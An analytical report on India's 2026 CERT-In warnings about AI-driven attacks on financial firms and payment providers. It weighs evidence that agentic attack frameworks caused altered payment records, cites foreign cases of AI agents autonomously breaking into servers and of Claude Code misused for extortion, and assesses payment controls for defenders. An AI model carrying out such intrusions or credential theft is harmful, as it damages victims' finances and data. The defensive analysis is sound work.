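Before making large transfers, the attackers sent very small ones to see whether the money would go through. Mint and Infosecurity Magazine's *India Warns of New AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks Targeting Financial Sector* reported that some were for ₹1. Companies also send ₹1 to pre-validate accounts, so such a payment is weak evidence of an attack by itself. CERT-In told firms to look for a small test payment to a new beneficiary followed by a large one.

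There is little public evidence that Crafty Falcon is a single group. Anyone can download the four frameworks, so finding the same tools at two victims does not show that the same people attacked both. Similar methods and timing are better evidence, although criminals copy each other's methods too. CERT-In may have stronger evidence that it has not made public, such as shared servers or mule accounts.

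The link to China is also uncertain. Khaleej Times' *India cyber agency warns of unauthorised payment transactions* (2026) reports that at least two of the tools have connections to China, and Infosecurity Magazine says investigators had linked most earlier campaigns using these tools to attackers based there. That is a reason to investigate Chinese groups, but the origin of a tool doesn't show who used it.

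### State Bank of India, AU Small Finance Bank and Spandana Sphoorty

ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns Banks, NBFCs, Fintechs As AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' Cyberattacks Escalate* (2026) reports that three lenders suffered cyberattacks in October. Only one of them reported losing money, and that theft took place in November.

State Bank of India, the country's largest lender, reported a suspected data leak. On 16 October, CERT-In, the Defence Cyber Agency and a private security provider alerted the bank to records on the dark web, a part of the internet that ordinary browsers and search engines do not reach. Mathur's *From SBI to ICICI* reports that the bank examined about 375,000 records and found 3,897 that contained customers' personal information. This information included names, telephone numbers, addresses and loan details. The bank was still investigating where the records came from, and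 it said that customers' balances were safe.

AU Small Finance Bank was also investigating a possible data leak from an outside platform, hosted by the software company Salesforce, that held limited information on the bank's vehicle-loan customers. According to Business Standard's *AU Small Finance Bank probes potential data leak on Salesforce platform*, a group calling itself ScarlettGroup claimed to have taken far more, including identity documents and bank statements, but nobody had independently verified this. The bank said its own systems were unaffected.

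Spandana Sphoorty, a microfinance lender, lost about ₹7.8 crore on 1 November when somebody transferred the money from one of its bank accounts to 82 beneficiary accounts, according to the stock-exchange filing cited in Business Standard's *Spandana Sphoorty reports ₹7.8 crore cyber fraud involving 82 accounts*. The company stopped the affected services and asked its bank to reverse the transfers and freeze the receiving accounts. It had cyber-fraud insurance, and The Tribune's *Spandana Sphoorty reports Rs 7.8 crore cyber fraud* says it was filing a claim.

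The Spandana theft resembles the campaign in several ways. The victim was an NBFC, the loss ran to several crores, the money went to many accounts, and 1 November was a Sunday. But the company said in its reported filing that the identities of those responsible were still under investigation, and it did not mention AI. The two banks did not attribute their incidents to Crafty Falcon either in their reported statements. CERT-In alerted State Bank of India to its leaked data, but that does not connect the leak to the payment thefts. In its reported descriptions of Crafty Falcon's victims, CERT-In gave types of business but no names.

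AU Small Finance Bank was also involved in a later theft, but as the bank that held the victim's account. On 9 and 12 November, intruders allegedly created 21 payments from an account that Niyogin Fintech, another NBFC, kept there. The company lost ₹5.23 crore, according to Free Press Journal's *Cyber Fraudsters Hack Fintech Firm’s Network* (2026). The false payments were on the bank's portal among about 300 other transactions. In its complaint, the company told police that one of its managers entered the one-time password that released the payments without checking them properly.

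Niyogin discovered the theft on 25 November, when it reconciled its records and found no loans behind the 21 payments. The reconciliation exposed the theft because the intruders had sent instructions to the bank without creating matching loans in the lender's system. The complaint, as reported, does not mention AI or Crafty Falcon.

### What investigators have measured elsewhere

CERT-In's warnings contain few numbers, but AI companies, Amazon and several security firms have published more detailed accounts of similar attacks abroad. These accounts offer a rough check on the agency's claims about how quickly and independently AOFs operate.

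In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its AI programming agent, to steal data and extort the victims. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The agent did some of the intrusion work itself, such as collecting credentials and getting into networks. The report covers one operation, which Anthropic found among its own users and shut down, so its figure doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed.

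In May 2026, Google's threat intelligence team reported that attackers had used AI to build an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The Next Web describes the flaw as a mistake in the program's high-level design. Google's team also described an "industrial-scale application of generative models" by attackers. What each company reports depends partly on what it can see. An attacker who connects ARTEX to DeepSeek, as the FBI's findings suggest many do, leaves no trace in Anthropic's records.

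Amazon investigated a campaign in which a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. A firewall controls the traffic entering and leaving a network. The attacker had limited technical skill and used commercial AI services to plan attacks, write tools and generate commands, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Threat Actor Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices in 55 Countries* (2026). The firewalls had weak passwords and no second sign-in check. The attacker usually abandoned better-defended targets for easier ones. The security firm Arete adds in *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices* that the AI-written tools handled routine tasks but often failed in unusual environments.

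Amazon's November 2026 report on Cairn describes an attack by agents in more detail. Amazon's investigators found a Cairn server that the operator had left open on the internet. They could reconstruct the attack step by step because the server held the operator's instructions and the agents' output. The attack began on 8 September and lasted about 48 hours. The operator gave the agents a list of addresses at universities in East Asia and told them to gain control of a server. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* report what followed.

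The agents tried to take over a database server for about 16 hours, using 148 actions, and failed. They also collected about 80 real usernames from public sources and spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, but none worked. Then they examined a medical imaging application and found a flaw that its developers did not know about. About 11 minutes after they began mapping how the application handled requests, they could place files on its server.

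The 11 minutes cover only part of the break-in. The agents gained full control of the server in a later session, although the IBTimes UK headline gives 11 minutes for that too. Their work on the database server averaged one action every six and a half minutes, which is hardly faster than a person typing, but they could continue for 16 hours without a break. The password attempts were much faster, at around 80 a minute, and a monitoring system should easily detect that many failed logins.

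A human operator still chose the targets and the goal. The operator also stepped in for one session to give the agents a connection into a second university's network and tell them to attack other machines there. Between these interventions, the agents decided what to try next without human direction. Hindustan Times' phrase "limited human involvement" fits this better than the claim of complete autonomy.

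Other investigators have examined more attacks. Help Net Security reports the three studies of Cairn in the table, and Shivam reports the one on ARTEX.

| Investigator | What it examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Gambit Security | A server from which an attacker used Cairn and two other AI tools against online shops | At least 27 companies compromised and more than 600,000 unexpired card records stolen |
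| NorForge | More than 20 Cairn control panels left open on the internet | More than 1,100 attack projects by the largest group; about one task in ten reached its goal, in just under 23 hours on average |
| Unit 42, part of Palo Alto Networks | 25 Cairn operations by one suspected China-linked group | 10 breaches |
| Check Point Research | Systems that had hosted ARTEX dashboards, and the databases of 10 of them | 2,557 systems, of which 1,608 were open to the public |

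NorForge reported a success rate of about 10 per cent and Unit 42 reported 40 per cent, but the two are hard to compare. NorForge counted tasks, mostly by financially motivated criminals, while Unit 42 counted whole operations by one group against semiconductor, defence and civil society organisations. Operators who leave their control panels open are also careless, and more careful ones may succeed more or less often.

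Even the lower rate is useful to a criminal who can make many attempts. If each task had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 tasks would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. The chances aren't independent in practice, because a well-defended organisation will probably resist repeated attempts, so the calculation applies better to a criminal who tries many lenders than to one who keeps attacking the same one.

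A failed attack can cost attackers almost nothing if they run their agents on stolen credentials. From 3 October to 5 November 2026, Amazon's decoy systems, which imitate real ones to attract attackers, received requests from ARTEX agents that contained the agents' working notes. CJ Moses, the company's security chief for these investigations, published the findings. In the most prominent campaign, the attackers stole the credentials customers use to pay for AI models, then used them to run agents that searched for more credentials. Amazon attributed the activity it saw, with moderate confidence, to several separate groups linked to China, which is another reason not to assume that everyone who uses ARTEX against Indian lenders belongs to Crafty Falcon.

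NorForge's average of nearly 23 hours and CERT-In's "few hours" cover different periods. NorForge measured how long successful tasks took to reach their goal, which can include many failed attempts to get in, while CERT-In measured from the moment the attackers had access. So an attack might spend most of a day trying to get in and still leave the victim only a few hours to react once it succeeds. The FBI's fastest ARTEX cases took less than three hours from first targeting a system to gaining privileged access, the kind of control an administrator has.

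The foreign cases support CERT-In's account of break-ins well. They give much less support to its account of unauthorised payments, because the attackers mostly took card details, personal data, AI credentials or control of computers. In the FBI's example of attacks on South Korean financial institutions, the reported loss was the personal information of about 67,000 people.

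## Does the evidence show that AI caused the payments?

The Hacker News told its readers on 23 November that AI-assisted attacks had triggered unauthorised payments. For this to be true of the payments CERT-In described three days earlier, four claims have to hold:

1. Unauthorised payments took place.
2. Attackers altered records or approval relationships to cause them.
3. Attackers used AOFs against Indian organisations.
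4. The same intrusions involved both the AOFs and the altered records.

CERT-In makes the first three claims in its November advisory. It does not make the fourth about the new cases outside finance.

### What CERT-In said on 20 November

CERT-In learned of the payments from reports it received, and it gives no names or amounts. The payments very likely happened, though, because an organisation has little to gain from falsely reporting a theft.

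The evidence for altered records is a little weaker. A victim can detect a changed account number by telephoning its supplier to check it, but finding out who changed the number, and how, takes more work. CERT-In calls the incidents both "reported" and "observed", and does not make clear whether its own analysts examined the affected systems or relied on the victims' explanations.

CERT-In found the AOFs itself, and the foreign investigations of ARTEX and Cairn make its finding easy to believe. CERT-In says the activity included attacks on credentials and unauthorised access to systems and data, so at least some attempts succeeded.

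CERT-In reports no link between the AOFs and the altered records. It describes the payment incidents first and then introduces its AI findings with the words "In separate threat-hunting activities". It does not list payments or changed business records among the results of the AOF activity.

"Separate" here describes how CERT-In got the information, and the same intruders could still be involved in both sets of cases. A public body that reports a missing payment may not know how anyone got into its provider's system, and a threat hunter who finds an AOF in a provider's network may not see what the intruder did later. The targets also overlap, since both halves of the advisory mention technology service providers. AOFs use valid credentials, which an attacker also needs to edit a supplier's bank details.

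All of this makes a link possible, but technology service providers are a broad category, and valid credentials are useful to almost any intruder. CERT-In may have better evidence that it has not published.

### How news reports worded it

At least four news organisations wrote their own accounts of the advisory. Mint published ANI's, and Business Standard and Khaleej Times published Reuters'. The Hacker News and IANS wrote the other two, with IANS's titled *CERT-In warns of AI-driven cyberattacks targeting payment systems across sectors* (2026).

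| Report | How it connects AI with the payments | Compared with CERT-In |
|---|---|---|
| ANI, in Mint | CERT-In found the AI tools "in separate investigations" | The same |
| Reuters, in Business Standard | CERT-In "also said" it had identified AI frameworks | No link, but the word "separate" is gone |
| The Hacker News | AI-assisted activity "has resulted in" the unauthorised payments | Adds a cause |
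| IANS | Criminals use AI tools "to manipulate business payment workflows" | Adds a cause and makes AI the means of tampering |

Khaleej Times published the Reuters text under a headline that did not mention AI. Reuters itself made a smaller error when it reported that some of the payments took place at service providers for banks and financial firms, whereas CERT-In had referred to the financial firms themselves.

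The Hacker News' headline about banks and fintech firms has some support, because CERT-In's earlier warnings connected AI tools with thefts from financial firms. The article's second paragraph wrongly extends the same cause to providers of government-linked payments and to payout platforms. The article later reports correctly that the AOF findings came from separate threat hunting.

IANS goes furthest. It also says that the criminals are targeting programming languages such as Java and PHP. CERT-In mentions no programming language in its account of the payment incidents. Its 4 November notice to financial firms did mention flaws in applications built with PHP and Node.js, as Business Standard reported, so IANS may have mixed up the two warnings. (Node.js runs JavaScript, which is a different language from Java.)

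Coverage of the earlier thefts from lenders has a similar problem. The headline of Financial Express' *NBFCs lose over Rs 300 cr in cyberattacks* adds that the thieves used AI to cover their tracks. In the passage the article quotes from the 9 October advisory, CERT-In mentions "the possible use of AI-assisted offensive tooling" and says that the time between break-in and theft had shortened. A different warning says that "the perpetrators" deleted records, but not that they used AI to do it.

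### The case for a link at financial firms

CERT-In's warnings to lenders are the best argument that AI played a part in unauthorised payments in India. By 4 November the agency had gone from "possible use" to naming four tools. It based this on incidents that victims had reported, and Business Standard says the agency's analysis found that the tools were used against the affected organisations. CERT-In therefore claims that these firms suffered both an AI-assisted attack and a theft. According to India TV News, the joint warning of 3 November makes the same connection.

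Some of the evidence for AI is indirect, such as the many near-identical attack scripts that Infosecurity Magazine mentions. A person who repeatedly asked a chatbot for scripts would leave much the same pattern without using an AOF.

According to The Indian Express' *12 NBFCs lose over Rs 65 crore in three months*, 12 lenders in and around Delhi lost more than ₹65 crore in three months. Lenders across India filed over 150 complaints in the same period, with total losses above ₹300 crore. Gaurav Tyagi, a deputy commissioner in Delhi Police's cyber-fraud unit, said investigators had "detected traces of AI" in the thefts. In one October case, a lender lost ₹3 crore, and investigators found that the thieves had used CyberStrikeAI to send it command scripts.

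That is the most specific public link between an AI tool and a theft from an Indian lender, but it covers about a twentieth of the ₹65 crore. It is also hard to match to the newspaper's list of the 12 losses, which has no October entry of ₹3 crore; the nearest is ₹3.93 crore. The police did not explain what the "traces" in the other cases were.

The thefts the police describe used forged requests, though the method resembles record alteration. The thieves looked for loans that a lender had approved but not yet paid out, then had the money sent to a mule account instead of the borrower's. The borrower and the debt were real, as they are when someone diverts a supplier's payment. But instead of changing the account number in the lender's records, the thieves put the false one in their own command, which they sent from a cloud server the lender's systems trusted.

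The thefts from lenders still give the headline some support. Criminals who already use AOFs to rob lenders have an obvious reason to try payout platforms next, and the new cases came to light only weeks after those thefts. This makes it fairly likely that AI played some part in at least one of the new cases. It does not show which one, and some or all of the attackers may have used only a stolen password.

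### Three meanings of "AI caused it"

The claim that AI caused a theft may mean that the theft would not have happened without AI, that AI made the theft faster or larger, or only that the thieves used AI at some point. Each meaning needs different evidence.

Thieves can steal from Indian lenders without AI. The hackers hired to rob Whizdm Finance in August 2025 took almost four times as much as the largest of the 12 Delhi losses, and police did not mention AI in their account. A particular thief may still have needed AI, which seems likely of the low-skilled attacker who used commercial AI services to break into 600 firewalls. To show this in an Indian case, investigators would need to know who the thieves were and what they could do without AI. Altering records takes little skill, because someone with the right login only has to type a new account number into a form.

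The claim that AI made thefts faster or larger has better support. It fits CERT-In's October finding that agentic tools had cut the time from break-in to final impact to "a few hours". A Delhi police officer also told The Indian Express that thieves were using AI to work faster and in bulk.

The speed of the transfers is not new, however. The New Indian Express' *Plumbers and hackers gang steal Rs 47 crore from Bengaluru NBFC* reports that the Whizdm thieves moved the money within two and a half hours, which works out at about 12 transfers a minute. Manral's *Delhi firm targeted by Hong Kong-based cyberfraudsters, Rs 41 crore siphoned off* describes a later theft with about 96 transfers in an hour and a half, or roughly one a minute. Those thieves took more money per minute than the Whizdm thieves, but only because their average transfer was about ₹43 lakh instead of under ₹3 lakh. An ordinary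 script can send payment instructions quickly, so any time AI saves must come mostly from the break-in.

Delhi Police said the thieves' malware typically stayed in a lender's system for seven or eight days while it gathered details of pending loans. That does not fit well with CERT-In's "a few hours", although the two agencies may be describing different cases.

The 150 complaints are perhaps the best sign that AI has increased the number of thefts, since a few people can use an AOF to attack many lenders. But neither CERT-In nor the police have published a figure for the same months of 2025. Any increase may also have happened because criminals copied a method that worked or found it easier to rent mule accounts.

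Breaking in faster helps an attacker less when the theft depends on altering records. An attacker who changes a supplier's account number on Monday still has to wait for Thursday's payment run. AI would help more by finding additional providers to break into.

The weakest claim is that AI was present in an attack. If the police are right about CyberStrikeAI, this is true of at least one theft from a lender. The police finding doesn't show how much the tool mattered, because other software can also send a script of commands. No public evidence shows that AI was present in the attacks that altered records outside finance.

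### Old weaknesses, faster attackers

In its advisory of 15 October, CERT-In said that the root weaknesses in all the recent AI-driven incidents were "conventional". Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* lists them. Organisations had left passwords and keys in program code or on public web pages, and never switched off old test interfaces. They had also stored payment keys unencrypted, given cloud users far too much access, and left control panels open to the internet.

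If the weaknesses are old, AI may be the wrong thing to blame. In The Indian Express' *Rogue AI agents target Indian systems*, Sandeep Shukla, the director of IIIT Hyderabad, said the real lesson was "about our organisations failing to do their job". He was contrasting this failure with AI agents' tendency to stray outside their test environments, but his argument also applies to criminals' agents. An executive at the security company Kaspersky gave the newspaper a figure that supports it. In over 80 per cent of the attacks the company investigated worldwide in 2025, the intruders got in through valid accounts, public-facing applications or trusted relationships.

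Other experts replied that speed and scale make the old weaknesses more dangerous. A key left in a small lender's code might go unnoticed for years if a person has to find it, because few skilled hackers would spend a week searching a company they have never heard of. An agent can search hundreds of such companies with little effort, so being small and obscure offers less protection. Repeated attacks also raise the losses, because a lender that repairs only part of the damage can lose money twice through the same weakness.

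Hindustan Times quotes CERT-In as saying that AI exploited these weaknesses faster, more exhaustively and at greater scale than human attackers. The agency gave no figures for human attackers, so readers cannot tell how large the difference is.

The two sides mostly address different questions. Shukla's point is about what organisations should have fixed, and a lender that removes an exposed key is protected against both people and AI agents. The reply is about how soon a thief will find the key and how much they will steal. Both can be right, because a theft can require both an exposed key and an attacker willing to look for it.

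The gaps in checking that CERT-In names in the payment cases explain why nobody stopped the payments. CERT-In does not say whether the attackers reached the altered records through an exposed key, a stolen password or an insider.

### The dispute over the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. As in the Indian payment cases, the victim's own systems authorised the transfers. This much larger theft led to a similar argument, and Binance published enough information to advance it.

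The next day, The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) reported that there was no evidence of AI in the theft, and the head of security at the cryptocurrency company Immunefi said he saw no sign of it. Yaffe-Bellany and Volz's *Cyber Heist*, however, reported warnings that thieves were increasingly using AI, and quoted the economist Eswar Prasad saying it was "turbocharging" hackers. The analytics firm Chainalysis inferred from thousands of rapid transactions that the thieves had automated their laundering, but automation need not involve AI, as the Whizdm theft suggests.

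Binance's first incident report, published on 3 November, describes AI as one part of the attack. According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), the attackers tricked an employee with a fake recruitment process and infected his work computer. On 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two other engineers' devices. One device had permission to deploy software, and nine days later the attackers used stolen credentials to run the script that began the theft. AI had also served as a kind of bait in June, when another engineer picked up malware while trying to install an AI coding tool.

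Binance's statement, quoted in The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026), listed the compromised AI tool as one of several techniques. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, called the attackers' use of the tool a new aspect of the attack. UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack* summarises his view that the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and the overly broad permissions required no language model.

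The AI tool contributed to the theft by leading the attackers to the device with the permission they needed, although Segal is right that most of the steps were ordinary. The attackers might have found another way in without the tool, and their months of preparation suggest they would have kept trying, so the evidence doesn't prove that the theft depended on AI.

In this case, it was reasonable on 30 October to say that nobody had evidence of AI use, but four days later a detailed account had shown otherwise. It is still reasonable to say this of the Indian cases outside finance, because no victim has published the steps of an attack.

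### Who was responsible

CERT-In has not said who altered the records. It calls the attackers in the financial-sector campaign Crafty Falcon, but has not publicly used that name for the cases outside finance.

Even within the financial sector, the name identifies very little. In *India flags Chinese-linked AI tools in hacking campaign against financial firms*, Vengattil and Manikandan reported that CERT-In did not say who was behind the breaches, where they operated or which incidents they carried out. CERT-In also did not say that a government had sponsored them.

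Some of the tools have reportedly been linked to China, but this does not show who used them. CrowdStrike said that a China-linked group had used ARTEX to spy on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, but ARTEX was free for anyone to download for months.

Internet addresses have a similar limit, because they can lead investigators to a server without identifying who paid for the attack. Manral reports that police traced several of the addresses used in the ₹41 crore theft to Hong Kong. The New Indian Express reports that in the Whizdm case, addresses in Hong Kong and Lithuania led police to five servers that the two men in Dubai had rented.

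The arrests so far have not settled whether AI caused the payments. Delhi Police had arrested 20 people in the 12 local cases, and a senior officer told The Indian Express that all of them had helped create or obtain mule accounts. Such people may know who wanted the accounts but are unlikely to know what software the intruders used.

### What is undisclosed, and what would decide the question

CERT-In has left out most of the details that would let anyone else test a link between AOFs and the altered records.

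| Undisclosed fact | What it would show about AI |
|---|---|
| Names of the victims | Nothing directly, but others could look for police complaints and company filings |
| Amounts stolen | Nothing, though they would show how serious the thefts were |
| Number of cases | Nothing, though it would show how common the method is |
| Dates of the alterations | Which tools the attackers could have used: a theft before July 2026 could not have involved the public release of ARTEX |
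| How the attackers gained access | Whether there was a break-in at all, or an insider or a deceived clerk made the change |
| Logs and other forensic evidence | Whether an AOF obtained the access that someone used to alter a record |

Only the last two could settle the question, and the payment system's own log would probably not be enough. It would show which login changed an account number and when, but the entry would look the same whether a person or an agent had typed it. Investigators would have to trace the login back to the break-in in which it was stolen. They could then look there for signs of an AOF, such as the agents' commands or a connection from a server known to run one.

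Evidence of this kind exists in some cases, such as the Cairn server that Amazon found. If Indian investigators found a similar server containing a payment provider's stolen credentials, and the provider's log showed that someone used them to change a beneficiary record soon afterwards, that would be strong evidence linking AI to that theft, but it would not establish what caused the others.

A finding that AI did not cause the payments would also need good records. If a provider's logs showed that an employee had made the change from their usual computer after receiving a fraudulent email, an AOF would be an unlikely explanation, though the criminal might have used a chatbot to write the email. Missing logs would leave the question open. In the attacks on lenders, the thieves deleted records, and if an audit finds an invented refund only months later, the provider may no longer have the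 logs from the day of the change.

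## Which controls would stop an altered record, and where they fail

A supplier whose money has gone to a mule account is in the same position whether the thief used an AOF or only a stolen password. Organisations can therefore choose payment controls without knowing what part AI played. Most of CERT-In's advice on the payment cases is to compare the payment system's records with information held outside it.

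### What CERT-In recommends

CERT-In's most specific advice is for organisations that rely on a technology provider. Mint reported that CERT-In urged them to check payment instructions and key records against independent sources, and to verify independently any change to a payment instruction, beneficiary or approval arrangement. The agency also warned that several approvals within one provider's system may offer limited protection if an attacker has compromised that system.

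KBY Technologies' *CERT-In Advisory*, a longer summary on a technology news site, adds two steps. The client should list the provider's accounts and connections that can change payment records or approve payments, and ask whether each one needs that permission. The client and provider should also agree in advance who can see the logs and how to suspend payments.

CERT-In asks technology providers and payout platforms to keep their clients' systems separate and to monitor changes to payment records together with the approvals and payments that follow. KBY Technologies also lists tighter restrictions on administrative accounts, which can often access many clients' data.

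The third group is anyone an AOF might attack, which is almost any organisation with systems on the internet. CERT-In tells them to review their business applications, critical records, user identities and connections to third parties, and to prepare their monitoring and incident response for automated intrusions. According to KBY Technologies' summary, this includes searching logs for unusual reconnaissance, logins, administrative activity and outbound transfers.

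The advice on AOFs helps keep attackers out or find them quickly. Independent verification also works against dishonest employees and deceived clerks, and a client can do much of it without the provider's help, for example by keeping its own list of suppliers' account numbers.

As reported, the recommendations set no amounts, waiting times or frequencies, so each organisation has to choose its own.

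### Why several approvals can count as one

CERT-In is wary of adding approvers inside one system, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose two people must approve each payment. Let *c* be the chance that both see false data, for example because their screens draw on the same altered record. Let *m* be the chance that a given approver misses a fraud he or she could have seen.

A fraud gets through in two ways. Either both approvers see false data, or the data would have revealed the fraud and both miss it anyway. The chance of missing a fraud is therefore:

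P(miss) = c + (1 − c)m²

The table uses invented values, with *c* at 0.05 and *m* at 0.1. In the last two rows, someone also checks the payment against an outside source, and that check misses 20 per cent of frauds.

| Checks on the payment | Calculation | Share of frauds missed |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 | 14.5% |
| Two approvers | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1² | 5.95% |
| Three approvers | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ | About 5.1% |
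| One approver and an outside check | 0.145 × 0.2 | 2.9% |
| Two approvers and an outside check | 0.0595 × 0.2 | About 1.2% |

The second approver is well worth having, but the third lowers the figure by less than one percentage point. Even a hundred approvers could not bring it below 5 per cent, because all of them would see the same false data. The outside check helps far more than a third approver, even though it misses 20 per cent of visible frauds and an individual approver misses only 10. It would do slightly better than the third approver even if it caught only 15 per cent of the remaining frauds.

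These results rest on the assumptions that the approvers judge separately and are equally careful, and that false data always fools them. In practice, a second approver may look less closely because a colleague has already approved the payment, which would raise *m*.

The value of *c* matters more. Five per cent is probably much too low for record alteration, though it might be reasonable across all kinds of payment fraud. When the false account number is already in the record and the approval screen shows only the supplier's name, as in the ₹48 lakh pump example, *c* is close to 1. If it were 0.9, two approvers would miss 90.1 per cent of such frauds and three 90.01 per cent. An outside check would cut the figure for two approvers to about 18 per cent.

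The calculation also assumes that the outside check is independent. It would not be if a clerk telephoned the supplier on a number stored in the same vendor file and the attacker had changed that number too. If the outside check fails every time the shared data are false, the result with the table's values is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1² × 0.2, or about 5.2 per cent, and nearly all the benefit is lost.

An organisation can make its second approval more independent by giving the second approver a different source to check. The finance director could compare the account number in the payment instruction with the one in the bank letter that the supplier sent when it registered, which the organisation keeps on file. The director still has to check properly, which Niyogin Fintech said its manager had not done.

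### Seven controls and three kinds of alteration

A control that works well against a false beneficiary record may be useless against an account number swapped after approval, or against a false approval relationship.

| Control | False beneficiary record | Number swapped after approval | False approval relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation with an outside record | Catches it | Catches it only if done after the swap | Catches it if the client keeps its own list of approvers |
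| Call-back to a known contact | Catches it | Misses it, because nobody sees a change to confirm | Catches it if staff call the manager who grants approval powers |
| Beneficiary-name check | Usually catches it | Catches it only if repeated just before payment | Catches it only if the thief names a false payee |
| Waiting period | Gives time to find it | Gives time only if the swap restarts the wait | Gives time if new approval powers must also wait |
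| Payment limit | Caps the loss | Caps the loss | Caps the loss if the limit is stored elsewhere |
| Separation of clients' systems | Confines the damage | Confines the damage | Confines the damage |
| Joint monitoring | Can catch it | Can catch it | Can catch it |

No published trial compares how the seven controls perform against altered records, so the entries are inferences from how each control works. Brazil provides some figures on payment limits and on the damage a shared provider can do.

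### Outside records and call-backs

Reconciliation with an outside record is the most direct control against a false account number. The client keeps a list of suppliers' account numbers that nobody can edit through the provider's system. Before each payment run, software or a clerk checks the payment instructions against that list and holds any payment whose account number differs.

A comparison made an hour before the payment run can stop a theft, but one made at the end of the month can only reveal it and show the client whom to call about recovering the money. For fast transfers through IMPS, even a daily comparison is too late unless it is done before the instruction goes to the bank.

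The outside list is no longer independent if it copies updates automatically from the provider, because it will also copy the false number. Some clients would find that their supposedly separate list was an export from the provider's database. An attacker who has broken into both the client and the provider could change both copies.

The main drawback is that clients would again have to maintain this information, which many hired a provider to avoid. If staff are slow to record genuine changes, the comparison will delay legitimate payments and colleagues will come to distrust it. A small public body could start with its 50 largest suppliers, which probably receive most of its money.

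When reconciliation finds a difference, someone has to decide which number is right. Staff usually do this with a call-back, phoning the supplier on a telephone number the organisation already knew and asking whether it has changed banks. Staff have to place the call themselves, since an incoming call proves little when the person who made the false change can also ring up to "confirm" it.

A call-back fails if the attacker has changed the stored telephone number or taken over the supplier's phone or email. It also fails if the person who answers is helping the attacker. Imitated voices are a growing problem too. CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (May 2026) lists voice and video deepfakes among the threats and recommends verification procedures for them. Calling a known number gives some protection against a cloned voice,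 since the attacker would also have to intercept the call.

If each call takes ten minutes, an organisation with 20 changes of bank details a month would spend less than three and a half hours a month on calls. A large payout platform with 10,000 changes a month would spend about 1,670 hours, or the working time of roughly ten people, so it needs a less labour-intensive way to decide which changes need a call.

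### Checking the account holder's name

One way to check a payee's account is to ask the receiving bank who holds it. IMPS already let payers see the account holder's name before sending money, and RBI's *Introduction of beneficiary bank account name look-up facility* (2024) extended this to NEFT and to Real Time Gross Settlement (RTGS), the central bank's system for larger transfers. The RBI told banks to offer the facility free of charge by 1 April 2025.

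The payer enters an account number and branch code, and the facility fetches the holder's name from the core computer system of the bank that holds the account. An attacker who edits the payout platform's records cannot change the name held at another bank, so the look-up provides an independent check. Payers can use it when they register a beneficiary and at any time afterwards. Both banks must keep logs of each query, which could help investigators if the platform's own logs are missing.

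The facility has several gaps as a defence against altered records. It displays a name, and the payer has to judge whether it matches. If no name appears, the payer may still go ahead. The RBI specified it for internet banking, mobile banking and bank branches, and its circular doesn't mention payment APIs or the bulk files companies use to pay many suppliers at once. A payout platform that sends instructions through an API would need a similar service from its bank or another method, such as the one-rupee test payment.

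A client can avoid part of this problem by looking up its largest payees through its own internet banking. That is safer than relying on a "name verified" mark on the provider's screen, since an attacker inside the provider's system may be able to change what the screen shows.

The check's success also depends on which mule account the thief chooses. An account in a stranger's name should stand out when the supplier is a pump maker, but a company account with a very similar name might not. Legitimate account names can also differ from the supplier's name, because a business may trade under one name and bank under another, and banks may shorten long names. A strict match will therefore hold many legitimate payments, but loosening it will let more fraudulent ones through.

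RBI has not shown how much fraud name look-up stops. Its *Annual Report* (2026) lists the facility among existing safeguards and describes authorised push payment fraud, in which a customer is tricked into sending money, as a continuing problem. This is weak evidence about altered records, because victims of such fraud often expect to pay a stranger, whereas a company paying an old supplier knows which name to expect.

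The extra minute spent looking up a name should be easy to justify for larger payments. The same report's totals for 2025–26 work out to an average of about ₹65 lakh per RTGS transfer, compared with about ₹50,000 per NEFT transfer.

### Waiting periods for new payees

A waiting period delays the first payment to a new payee so that someone has time to discover a problem. The RBI has considered one for the public, suggesting that the payer's bank could hold transfers above ₹10,000 to new payees for an hour (Outlook Business, *RBI Proposes 1-Hour Delay for Transactions Above ₹10,000 to Fight Digital Fraud*). The RBI published the proposal in a discussion paper on 9 April and took comments until 8 May (RBI, 2026).

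The proposal would not cover most of the payments in CERT-In's cases, because it mainly concerns individuals, sole proprietors and partnership firms. Vixio's *India Considers Measures to Fight Rising Digital Payments Fraud* explains that the RBI thinks an hour's delay could break a fraudster's psychological hold over the victim, and that the RBI's paper points to similar delays in the UK, Singapore and Sweden. But when an attacker has altered a record, no employee is under anyone's influence, so the finance director who approved the pump payment would still have believed it was genuine an hour later.

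In that example, three days passed between the false change and the payment run, but nobody used the time, so the delay made no difference. A waiting period helps only if it triggers a check, such as a message to the supplier's old contact address saying that its bank details have changed and giving the date of the next payment. The supplier can then object before the money leaves.

The waiting period also has to restart with each new account number. If the software counts from the date a payee was registered, it will apply no wait to a pump maker that has supplied a water board for years, even if somebody replaced the pump maker's account number on Monday. To help against false approval relationships, the wait has to restart with each new approval power too.

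Thieves can wait out a delay, and police have described malware that stayed in lenders' systems for a week or more. The delay should be counted in working days because those who attacked financial firms preferred weekends and holidays.

The wait delays payments to honest suppliers who have changed banks. Lenders have a harder problem because nearly all their borrowers are new payees, and a three-day wait would remove the main attraction of an instant loan.

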